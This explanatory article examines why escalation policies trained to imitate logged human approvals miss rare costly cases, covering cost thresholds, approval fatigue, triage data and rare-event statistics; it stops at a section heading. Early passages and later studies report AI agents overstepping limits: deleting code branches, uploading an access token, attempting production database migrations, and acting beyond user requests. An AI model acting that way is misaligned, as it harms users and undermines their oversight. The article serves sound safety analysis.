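# Why escalation policies learned from logged human choices fail on rare costly cases

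## What is an escalation policy, and how is one learned from human choices?

An escalation policy is a rule that determines, for each case, whether an automated system acts on its own or hands the case to a person. Support chatbots that can transfer a customer to a human have one, as do bank fraud filters and coding assistants that ask before deleting a file. An engineer can write the policy by hand as a list of conditions, but it often takes less work to train a model on a log of past cases. The log records the information available at the time, what a person chose, and sometimes what happened next. Training a model to reproduce the choices in a log is called imitation learning, or behavioural cloning.

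Policies built this way can match human choices nearly all the time and still fail in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. A costly case is a rare case in which acting without escalation causes a large loss. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, lists some from the company's incident records. Its coding agents (programs in which a language model takes actions to carry out a task) deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

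A miss is a costly case that the policy does not escalate, and the miss rate is the share of costly cases that the policy misses. A false alarm is a harmless case that the policy escalates. The base rate is the share of all cases that are costly.

### Where the logs come from

Logs of this kind accumulate wherever people approve, supervise or sort cases as part of their ordinary work, so nobody has to commission them.

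| Setting | The case | Counts as "act" | Counts as "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | A command the agent proposes | User approves it | User refuses it |
| Web agent | The agent's next click or entry | User lets it continue | User pauses it or takes over |
| Robot | The current scene and planned movement | Operator keeps watching | Operator takes the controls |
| Fraud screening | A purchase that raised an alert | Analyst lets it through | Analyst stops it or refers it upward |
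| Emergency triage | An arriving patient | Nurse assigns a routine priority | Nurse calls a doctor at once |
| Child-welfare hotline | A phoned-in report | Screener closes the call | Screener refers it for investigation |

"Act" here means letting the default course run, which for a hotline screener is to open no investigation.

Some logged human choices are hard to classify as approvals or refusals. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest approval prompts in agent products offer only allow or deny. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plans. Whoever builds the training set has to label an edited action as an approval or a refusal, though it is not clearly either.

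Who made the choice also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates escalations that an algorithm triggered from those that human workers started. A model trained on both would partly learn to imitate the algorithm.

Robot takeovers raise a similar problem with timing. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) logged 2,823 attempts by a human operator to rescue a simulated robot from its own failures. An annotator marked the interval in which each failure began, and the protocol picked a random moment within it for the takeover. Behavioural cloning on that log can teach a robot how to recover, but not when a person would have stepped in, because no person chose the moment. HG-DAgger, an earlier robot-learning method that Li and colleagues describe, lets the human decide when to take over, and only logs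 of this kind record escalation choices.

How often people intervene varies widely between settings. *MILE* (2025) modelled when people take over a robot, and participants in its user study did so around 30–40% of the time. In approval and screening work, the intervention rate can be a few per cent, and the costly cases are rarer still.

### From log to training data

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole process of turning human choices into a learned policy. Twenty people each did twenty web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, alongside an agent they could interrupt at any time. The researchers recorded every action, who took it and what the page looked like.

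Each step of a task then became one training example. The input, or context, was the steps so far, the current page (a screenshot plus a text outline of its elements), and the action the agent proposed to take next. The label was 1 if the user intervened at that step and 0 if not. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on these pairs, meaning they trained the models further to output one of two words for each context, one for asking the user and one for carrying on. They put all the steps from a task in either the training set or the test set, so no test step came from a task used in training. This left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, with about one intervention for every seven steps without one.

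They also dropped the group of users who never intervened, since those records contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for studying interventions, but it makes them more common in the training data than among users at large. Such choices are easy to forget by the time someone deploys the model.

The training objective is simple to write down. Call the context of logged case number i x_i, and the person's choice a_i. For a log of n cases, training searches for the policy π with the lowest

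average disagreement = (1/n) × the number of cases in which π(x_i) differs from a_i.

In practice the software minimises a smoother substitute for this count and estimates the probability q(x) that a person would escalate a case with context x. If people escalated a fraction q of the cases like x, a policy that acts on all of them disagrees with the log on a fraction q of them, and a policy that escalates all of them disagrees on 1 − q. The policy that disagrees least therefore escalates only when q is above one half. This calculation does not use what happened after the person chose.

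### What the model could learn instead

The person's choice is one of three targets a builder could train a policy to predict. A policy trained on this target predicts whether someone would have escalated a case, which they may do for ordinary reasons. The users Guo and colleagues studied stepped in to correct errors, but also because they had not told the agent which brand of toothpaste they wanted. Interrupting to give a missing preference is reasonable, but it is almost no evidence of danger.

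A second target is the later outcome, meaning whether acting led to harm. This can be confused with the human's choice, because both may come from people. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) store them as separate fields in *Who Should Predict?*. In their chest X-ray example, the human's prediction is one radiologist's reading, while the true label might be the consensus of three or more other radiologists. Most working logs have no such second opinion, so the outcome column is blank for many cases.

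The remaining target is the expected cost of each action, acting or escalating. Calculating it requires an outcome probability and costs assigned to the harm and the review. The policy then picks the action with the lower expected cost. Mozannar and colleagues use a training loss of this form, which penalizes the system for its own errors when it decides and for the human's errors when the human decides. Training a policy to choose between a model and an expert in this way is called learning to defer.

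The three targets can give different answers for the same case. Suppose people escalated 200 of 10,000 logged cases that look alike, and 50 of the 10,000 would cause harm if the system acted alone. A model of the person's choice estimates a 2% chance of escalation, so a policy that copies the more likely choice acts. A model of the outcome estimates a 0.5% chance of harm, and if it outputs only the more likely result, it predicts "harmless" every time. But if each harm costs $10,000 and each review costs $10, acting alone costs $50 per case on average, five times as much as a review, so comparing costs favors escalation.

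### The cost rule

To state the general rule, let p be the probability that acting on a case causes harm, H the loss if it does, and r the cost of one human review.

- Acting costs p × H on average.
- Escalating costs r, whatever the case.
- Escalating is therefore cheaper whenever p × H > r, that is, whenever p > r/H.

The fraction r/H is the threshold, the estimated probability at which the policy switches from acting to escalating. Its inverse, H/r, is the cost ratio, which is the loss from a miss divided by the cost of one review. A higher cost ratio means a lower threshold.

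*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of when language models hand decisions back, states the same rule in terms of the model's probability of being right. The model escalates when that probability falls below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should be at least 75% sure before it acts. If an error costs a thousand times as much, it should be 99.9% sure. The paper proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the probabilities are calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of harm turn out harmful.

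### Chow's reject rule and its assumptions

The rule is older than most of machine learning. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked it out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints that paper together with Chow's sequel of 1970. The machine could name a character or reject it as unreadable, and in the sequel a rejected character went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Chow gave a cost to each result: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading. The cheapest policy rejects a character when the probability of its likeliest reading is below

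(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c).

If the cost of a correct reading is zero, this becomes 1 − w_r/w_m, the formula that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use for language models.

In the two-class version described in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and rejects everything in between. An escalation policy can do only one thing without a person, which is to act, so it needs only one of these two thresholds.

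Chow's result depends on good probabilities, and Chow's 1957 paper acknowledges that realistic estimates of the noise in printed characters are usually hard to get. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

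This is a bit too strict in practice. According to the 2020 analysis, a machine with a cutoff of 80% does not need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because the decision is the same. Errors matter only when they move a case across the threshold. An error of 0.1 percentage points rarely does this when the threshold is in the middle of the scale. At a threshold of 0.1%, the same error is as large as the threshold itself and can make a case with a real risk of 0.15% look like one with a risk of 0.05%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that expected cost rises as the bias grows.

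The cost rule also depends on how the probability is estimated. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. An ambiguous case falls in a region where the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, and a threshold on the estimated probability suits it well. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. The model still estimates a probability for it, possibly with very high confidence, and the cost rule uses that estimate as if it were reliable.

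Chow's rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers instead stop only a fraction s of the harms that reach them, the expected cost of escalating is r + (1 − s) × p × H, so escalating is worthwhile only when p > r/(s × H). If reviewers stop half of these harms, the threshold doubles. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a review from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, points out that the human may do no better than the model on some of the cases that are hardest for the model. The reviewer's time would then be better spent on cases that are somewhat easier for the model but where the human does better.

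Treating the cost of a review as fixed is also a simplification. In the Alibaba experiment, chats that passed to a human after the AI reached its technical limits ran 19.1% longer than comparable chats that humans handled throughout. Chats handed over after the customer's mood had worsened ran 40.8% longer, and the human was much less able to restore the quality of service. Reviewers are also scarce. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), whose examples include chatbots, IT helpdesks and fraud screening, treats escalation as a queueing problem in which the system must divide limited human time among different kinds of request. These complications don't overturn the two-cost rule, but they make r less exact than the formula suggests.

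### An example in figures

One set of invented figures is enough to follow the argument from here on.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Logged cases | 100,000 |
| Costly cases among them | 100 |
| Cases people escalated | 3,000 |
| Costly cases people escalated | 14 |
| Cost of one review | $10 |
| Cost of one miss | $10,000 |

The example's proportions roughly follow Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where users approved 97% of permission prompts and paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The people in the example produced 86 misses and 2,986 false alarms. The cost ratio is 1,000, so the rule is to escalate any case with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. The base rate also happens to be 0.1%, so a case the policy has no information about falls exactly on the threshold. The example assumes 100 costly cases, but that count could rarely be determined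 from a real log.

A policy learned from such a log can fail to follow the 0.1% rule for several reasons. The people may have chosen badly, especially on the costly cases. Even if they chose well, the log may contain too few escalated cases for a model to learn what they have in common. Training also counts every disagreement with the human choice equally, although a miss here is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

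The fourth fault is missing information about outcomes. The log never contains the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the person had made the other choice. It often has selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. For example, Leitão and colleagues note that a purchase can prove fraudulent only if nobody declined it. There may also be hidden confounding, the bias that arises when the person acted on something that is missing from the log and also affects the outcome. These gaps also hamper off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under an old one. The fifth fault is distribution shift, which appears only after launch, when the cases the policy handles differ from those in the log.

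## Are the human choices in the log right about the rare cases?

Imitation learning treats whatever the person chose as the right answer. This does little damage in routine cases, because letting the system act is nearly always right. In costly cases, the damage depends on how often people recognize the danger, which can be measured only by planting test cases or checking records of what happened later.

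### Dangerous commands at the permission prompt

Anthropic commissioned a direct test and published it in August 2026, as it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a model called a classifier screens each proposed command and handles most approvals in place of the user. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare the classifier with human users.

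Each tester worked through a coding session in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

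The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through 6 that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because the code was not their own and they had little to lose if something broke. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more closely than usual. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. It did not publish how often the testers refused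 harmless commands, so it is hard to tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognizing the danger and how many from refusing a prompt now and then.

Figures from ordinary use provide less direct evidence of the same problem. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most of the requested actions are presumably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

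Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from who uses manual approval and for what. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

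Some recorded approvals may be for actions that nobody reviewed. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a log marks the resulting actions as approved, a model trained on it will learn to imitate approvals that no person gave.

### Why people approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, said they read nothing and tested the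 result afterwards.

This is usually called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline, so a system should not treat it alone as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time. Their conclusion applies directly to imitation learning.

People do not necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action as it came up. A second group first set standing rules, and then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. The second group approved 66.8% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40.3%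 in the first. The comparison is imperfect because people in the second group saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them, but it still suggests that the number of prompts is not the whole problem.

Rarity itself seems to make people miss more targets. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff replicated it in 2007 in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with 20 people looking for tools among other objects. The miss rate was 10% when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%.

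The effect also appears among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to the trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

When targets are rare, people mainly change how much evidence they demand before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, calls this threshold the criterion and separates it from sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while the change in sensitivity was small and statistically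 indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Someone who approves commands all day gets a rough version of this feedback, since things almost never go wrong after an approval. This is only an analogy, because finding an object in a picture is a different task from working out what a command will do.

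Fleck and Mitroff object that in many of these misses, people noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. When they let people correct their previous answer, the miss rate at 2% prevalence fell to 10%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention instead. If Fleck and Mitroff are right, a log should store corrections as well as first answers. When a user approves a command and cancels it two seconds later, a log that keeps only the first click records a mistaken approval without its correction.

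None of these laboratory miss rates comes close to the 86% in Anthropic's test. Most of the rare-target experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of trials, and people may miss more when targets are rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity probably explains only part of what happens at permission prompts, because some people approve commands without reading them, whereas people searching a picture are at least looking at it.

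### Emergency triage

Hospitals have recorded escalation choices, and what happened afterwards, for much longer than software companies have. Nurses in many US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index to sort arriving patients into five levels, from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) compared those levels with outcomes in 135,470 adult visits from 2007 to 2015. About 2% of the patients went straight to intensive care or died in the hospital.

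The nurses under-triaged 50.4% of these critically ill patients, counting levels 1 and 2 as escalation. This somewhat overstates the problem, because four in five of the patients they missed were in level 3, which is "urgent", not routine.

Raita and colleagues then trained models on the outcomes, using only information available at triage, such as age, vital signs, existing illnesses and the main complaint. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified 86% of the critically ill patients. Part of the improvement came from flagging more people. The random forest flagged 13,652 of the 40,641 patients in the test set, while the nurses had placed 5,814 in the top two levels. But the models also ranked patients better. Given a random pair of patients, one who was critically ill and one who was not, the best model gave the critically ill patient the higher score 86% of the time,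 compared with 74% for the nurses' levels, counting ties as half.

Those records are more than a decade old, but recent work still reports high error rates. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* (2025) cites under-triage rates of 20–30% with the same index, even among high-acuity patients, and a rate of 23.6% overall at the hospital it studied.

Measured error rates depend heavily on what counts as the right answer. The literature review in *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* describes a study of 500 patients that compared nurses' triage decisions with those of emergency doctors instead of with later outcomes. By that standard, the nurses under-triaged only 3.4% of the most urgent group, while the most accurate AI model under-triaged 42.6%. A nurse and a doctor can agree about a patient and both be wrong, so comparison with outcomes is a harder test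 and more relevant to an escalation policy.

### What a faithful imitator does with these choices

If people escalate a certain kind of costly case less than half the time, a model that copies their more likely choice acts on every such case instead of escalating it. In the running example, if the 100 costly cases look alike to the model, it escalates none of them, and misses rise from 86 to 100. The model is less safe than the people it copied, even though its choices differ from theirs on only 14 of the 100 cases.

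The same arithmetic can also make the model more accurate than the people it learned from. If people catch 70% of some kind of costly case and miss the rest through random lapses, the most common label for that kind is "escalate". The model learns to escalate all of them, because taking the majority answer removes the random errors.

Yan's experiment shows both effects. The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For six of the seven overreaching actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, most people said no. A model that recognized each action and copied the majority would therefore block six out of seven, or 86%. The seventh was a phone call to the airport that the user had not requested. Of the 34 people, 30 approved it, so the model would too.

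So the catch rate for each kind of case matters more than the overall rate. An average close to one half, like the one in the US triage data, could come from nurses nearly always recognizing some groups of patients and nearly always missing others. The imitator would then catch every patient in the groups nurses usually recognize and miss everyone else.

### Lowering the threshold

A good reply to this argument is that a builder can set the policy to escalate even when the estimated probability that a person would do so is much lower than one half. The policy's success then depends on whether that estimate is higher for costly cases than for harmless ones.

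Let c be the share of costly cases that people escalate and f the share of harmless cases that they escalate. Suppose their errors are random, in the sense that the chance of escalation depends only on whether the case is costly. If a case has probability p of being costly, the probability q that a person escalates it is

q = f + (c − f) × p.

As long as c is larger than f, q rises whenever p rises. Ranking cases by the chance that a person would escalate them then gives the same order as ranking them by danger, even if people miss most of the costly ones. In the running example c is 14% and f is 2.99%, which gives these values:

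| Chance that the case is costly (p) | Chance that a person escalates it (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.99% |
| 0.1% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 3.10% |
| 10% | 4.09% |
| 50% | 8.49% |
| 100% | 14.00% |

No case has a predicted probability of escalation near 50%, so a policy with the default threshold never escalates. Lowering the threshold to 5% would improve the policy without new data, because it would then escalate every case with more than about an 18% chance of being costly.

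It still falls well short of the cost rule's 0.1% threshold. A case at that threshold has a score of 3.00%, while a case with no risk has a score of 2.99%. Even the average escalation rate across all 100,000 cases has a sampling error of about 0.05 percentage points, which is five times that gap. People's mistakes compress the whole range of danger into a narrow band of scores, so the differences at the low end become too small to measure.

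Approval fatigue harms the ranking less than expected. If people approve half of all prompts without reading them, c and f both fall by half, and people still escalate costly cases more often than harmless ones by the same factor. The findings of Caruso and colleagues also support the reply. If rarity changes how much evidence people demand but not how well they tell cases apart, lowering the model's threshold compensates for people having raised theirs.

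People do seem to escalate costly cases more often than others in the settings where both rates are available.

| Setting | Costly cases escalated | Other cases escalated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Anthropic) | 13.6% | about 3% | about 4.5 |
| Everyday assistant (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | about 10 |
| Emergency triage (Raita and colleagues) | 50% | 14% | about 3.7 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because it compares paid testers with the rejection rate of ordinary users. The second row counts some mild overreach as "costly", such as a $12 insurance policy. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, so the participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous command in a thousand.

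In the triage data, if level 3 also counted as escalation, the nurses' levels would catch 90% of the critically ill patients but escalate 63% of all patients. The random forest trained on outcomes caught 86% of the critically ill while flagging 34% of all patients. A model trained to imitate the nurses might do better than their raw levels because it would average out differences between individual nurses, but it could not correct a mistake that most of them make.

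### Errors that people share

When errors are not random and people misjudge the same kind of case in the same way, the model learns a low score for that kind of case, and no reasonable threshold picks it out. The call to the airport to confirm a flight is a mild example. About 12% of people refused it, compared with 5.9% for the actions that the task required. A threshold low enough to catch the call would probably also stop some of the required actions. The 30 people who approved the call were arguably right, since confirming a flight is helpful and the call counts as overreach only because nobody had asked for it.

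Permission prompts for coding agents produce more serious shared errors, because they show the command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine even when the script contains malicious code, so users approve the harmful script as often as a harmless one. For this kind of case c equals f, and the score carries no information about the danger.

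Anthropic's results hint at the same thing. People refused 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands are hard for both people and models to recognize as dangerous.

In laboratory visual search tasks, people also miss some of the same targets repeatedly. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In displays that mixed two kinds of target, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent.

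In triage, nurses tend to make the same errors on patients with recognizable features. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Nurses there assigned a triage level on arrival, and the treating doctor assigned another at the end of the visit, knowing the outcome. Of the patients whom nurses sent to the low-acuity area, 18.4% should have had a higher priority. The odds of this mistake were 2.2 times as high for patients of 70 or over as for those under 30, and nearly twice as high for chest pain as for general complaints. The nurses had passed competency exams and took refresher training every year. A model that imitated them would have age and chest pain among its inputs, so it would learn to under-rate the same patients.

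Fatigue can also cause shared errors. Refusals in Anthropic's test fell sharply late in the session. The training examples that Guo and colleagues built for web agents included all the steps taken so far. A model with that input could learn that people rarely intervene late in a session, and so escalate less often at that stage, whatever the command.

More data of the same kind does not correct errors that people share, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Keeping only the cases on which people mostly agree, a common way of cleaning a log, can even make the log worse, because it removes random lapses but leaves shared errors in. In Yan's group, people agreed more on the airport call than on any other overreaching action.

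## What goes wrong when only a few logged cases were escalated?

Imitation can fail even when every choice in the log is right. In the running example, people would have escalated exactly the 100 costly cases and let the other 99,900 go ahead. The model would still have only 100 examples from which to learn to recognize a costly case.

### Why never escalating scores well

A policy that never escalates matches this log 99.9% of the time. A policy that catches 60 of the 100 costly cases and raises 70 false alarms differs from the log 110 times, so it scores slightly lower than one that never escalates.

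*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for rare classes, describes an early example from mammography. A decision tree was about 97% accurate on the data, but always giving the more common answer was 97.68% accurate.

The web-agent study by Guo and colleagues shows the same effect in an escalation policy. Their dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks, in which the agent took 2,748 steps and people took 1,476. People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported rates.

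| Policy | Interventions caught (of 37) | Needless questions (of 214) | Step accuracy | F1 on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B, before fine-tuning | 34 | 188 | 0.239 | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 0.641 | 0.318 |

The best fine-tuned model has the same step accuracy as never asking, because its 8 catches and 8 needless questions cancel out. Its F1 score is only slightly higher than that of asking every time. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of interventions caught and the share of questions that were needed. The model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test, so few that its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 37%.

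Guo and colleagues report a 61.4–63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy from fine-tuning. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.239 to 0.853 because it asked much less often. Before fine-tuning, it asked at nearly every step and missed 3 interventions. Afterwards, it asked at 16 steps and missed 29.

Gemini caught 21 interventions without any fine-tuning. Its accuracy is far below that of never asking, but it would be a better choice than the fine-tuned Gemma wherever a missed intervention is more than about five times as bad as a needless question. Gemma has the better timing score (0.303 against 0.243), which penalizes questions asked before the step where the user intervened.

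These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the study left out the users who never intervened. Interventions in CowCorpus are also more than a hundred times as common as costly cases in the running example.

Guo and colleagues also put their models into a working browser agent, which 16 people rated 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Users gave it good marks for avoiding unnecessary interruptions, but they would get that benefit from any policy that rarely asks them anything, even one that misses the cases that matter.

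### Rare cases set the precision

A longer log helps only if it contains more harmful cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 similar commands caused harm. The estimated risk is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so we can't tell from the log whether the true risk is above or below the example's 0.1% threshold. Adding 90,000 harmless commands of other kinds doesn't narrow that interval. With 100 harmful commands in 100,000 similar ones, the interval narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

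Logistic regression is a standard model that adds up weighted features of a case and turns the total into a probability. Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the variance of the model's estimates shrinks in proportion to the number of rare events, not the size of the whole dataset. Allison (2012) writes in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 events in 100,000 cases are plenty, although the rate is the same.

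King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain why common cases add so little information. A case with estimated event probability π contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π). A case at 10% contributes about 90 times as much as a case at 0.1%, and rare events tend to have the higher estimates. In King and Zeng's data, 1,042 of 303,814 pairs of countries were at war. They concluded that researchers could discard nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with little effect on the findings, provided they corrected for the omission.

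Recording more detail about every escalated case and a modest random sample of the others is usually better than storing millions of routine approvals. When extra detail is expensive to collect, King and Zeng suggest stopping at roughly two to five common cases for each rare one.

### Why small probabilities come out too small

Having few escalated cases also biases the estimates. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events.

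The log contains so many harmless cases that it covers their full range, including the ones that look dangerous. It contains few costly cases, so it probably misses the ones that look least dangerous. The model therefore places the boundary between the two groups too far toward the dangerous-looking cases, and the probabilities it gives cases near the boundary are too low.

For a simplified model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the constant term as

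bias ≈ (m − 0.5) / (n × m × (1 − m)),

where n is the number of cases and m is the average probability of the event. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 100 costly cases the estimated odds are about 0.5% too low, which hardly matters. With 5 they are about 10% too low.

The second reason is that a single best estimate leaves out the uncertainty around it. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. When a probability is small, an increase in log-odds raises it by more than an equal decrease lowers it, so averaging over the plausible values gives a higher figure than the single best estimate. By King and Zeng's approximation, an estimate of 0.08% with a standard error of 1 in log-odds becomes 0.12%, which crosses the 0.1% threshold. This adjustment makes the estimates somewhat more biased but reduces their total error.

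In simulations, King and Zeng measured the largest gap, across levels of risk, between the ordinary probability and the corrected one.

| Cases | Share that are events | Approximate number of events | Widest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 1 |

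The datasets with 28 and 30 events have nearly the same gap, although one dataset is twenty times as large as the other. Allison's point also holds here. The small number of events causes the bias, and rarity matters only because it keeps that number small. In a log with hundreds of similar costly cases, this bias would be minor compared with the other problems in this section.

### Several kinds of costly case

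Costly cases, however, are seldom all similar. Deleting a code branch, leaking an access token and damaging a production database have little in common except the harm. If the 100 costly cases fall into 20 equal kinds, the model has five examples of each. Other kinds will be missing from the log entirely. A kind that occurs on average once in 100,000 cases is absent from about 37% of logs with 100,000 cases.

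Simple models also blend different kinds of rare cases together. *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Owen, 2007) shows that, under mild conditions, as the number of common cases grows without limit while the rare cases stay fixed, logistic regression's feature weights come to depend on the rare cases only through their average. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average changed the feature weights by much less than their sampling uncertainty.

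Suppose a bank's costly purchases are either tiny, because thieves are testing a stolen card, or very large. Their average may be an ordinary amount. If harmless amounts follow a bell curve, Owen's formula for the weight on the amount is

weight = (average of costly cases − average of harmless cases) / variance of harmless cases.

The model gives the purchase amount a weight of about zero, even though the amount would reveal both kinds of fraud. An engineer who knew about both could add a feature for how unusual the amount is. Decision trees and neural networks can find the two regions without that feature, but they need enough examples in each.

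CowCorpus shows how few examples can remain when a builder divides a log. Guo and colleagues trained separate models for groups of users with different habits. The group that tended to take over late and finish the task themselves supplied only 11 of the 131 intervention steps. The model trained for that group did worse on that group's data than a model trained on a different group, which had supplied 37 steps.

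### Resampling the log

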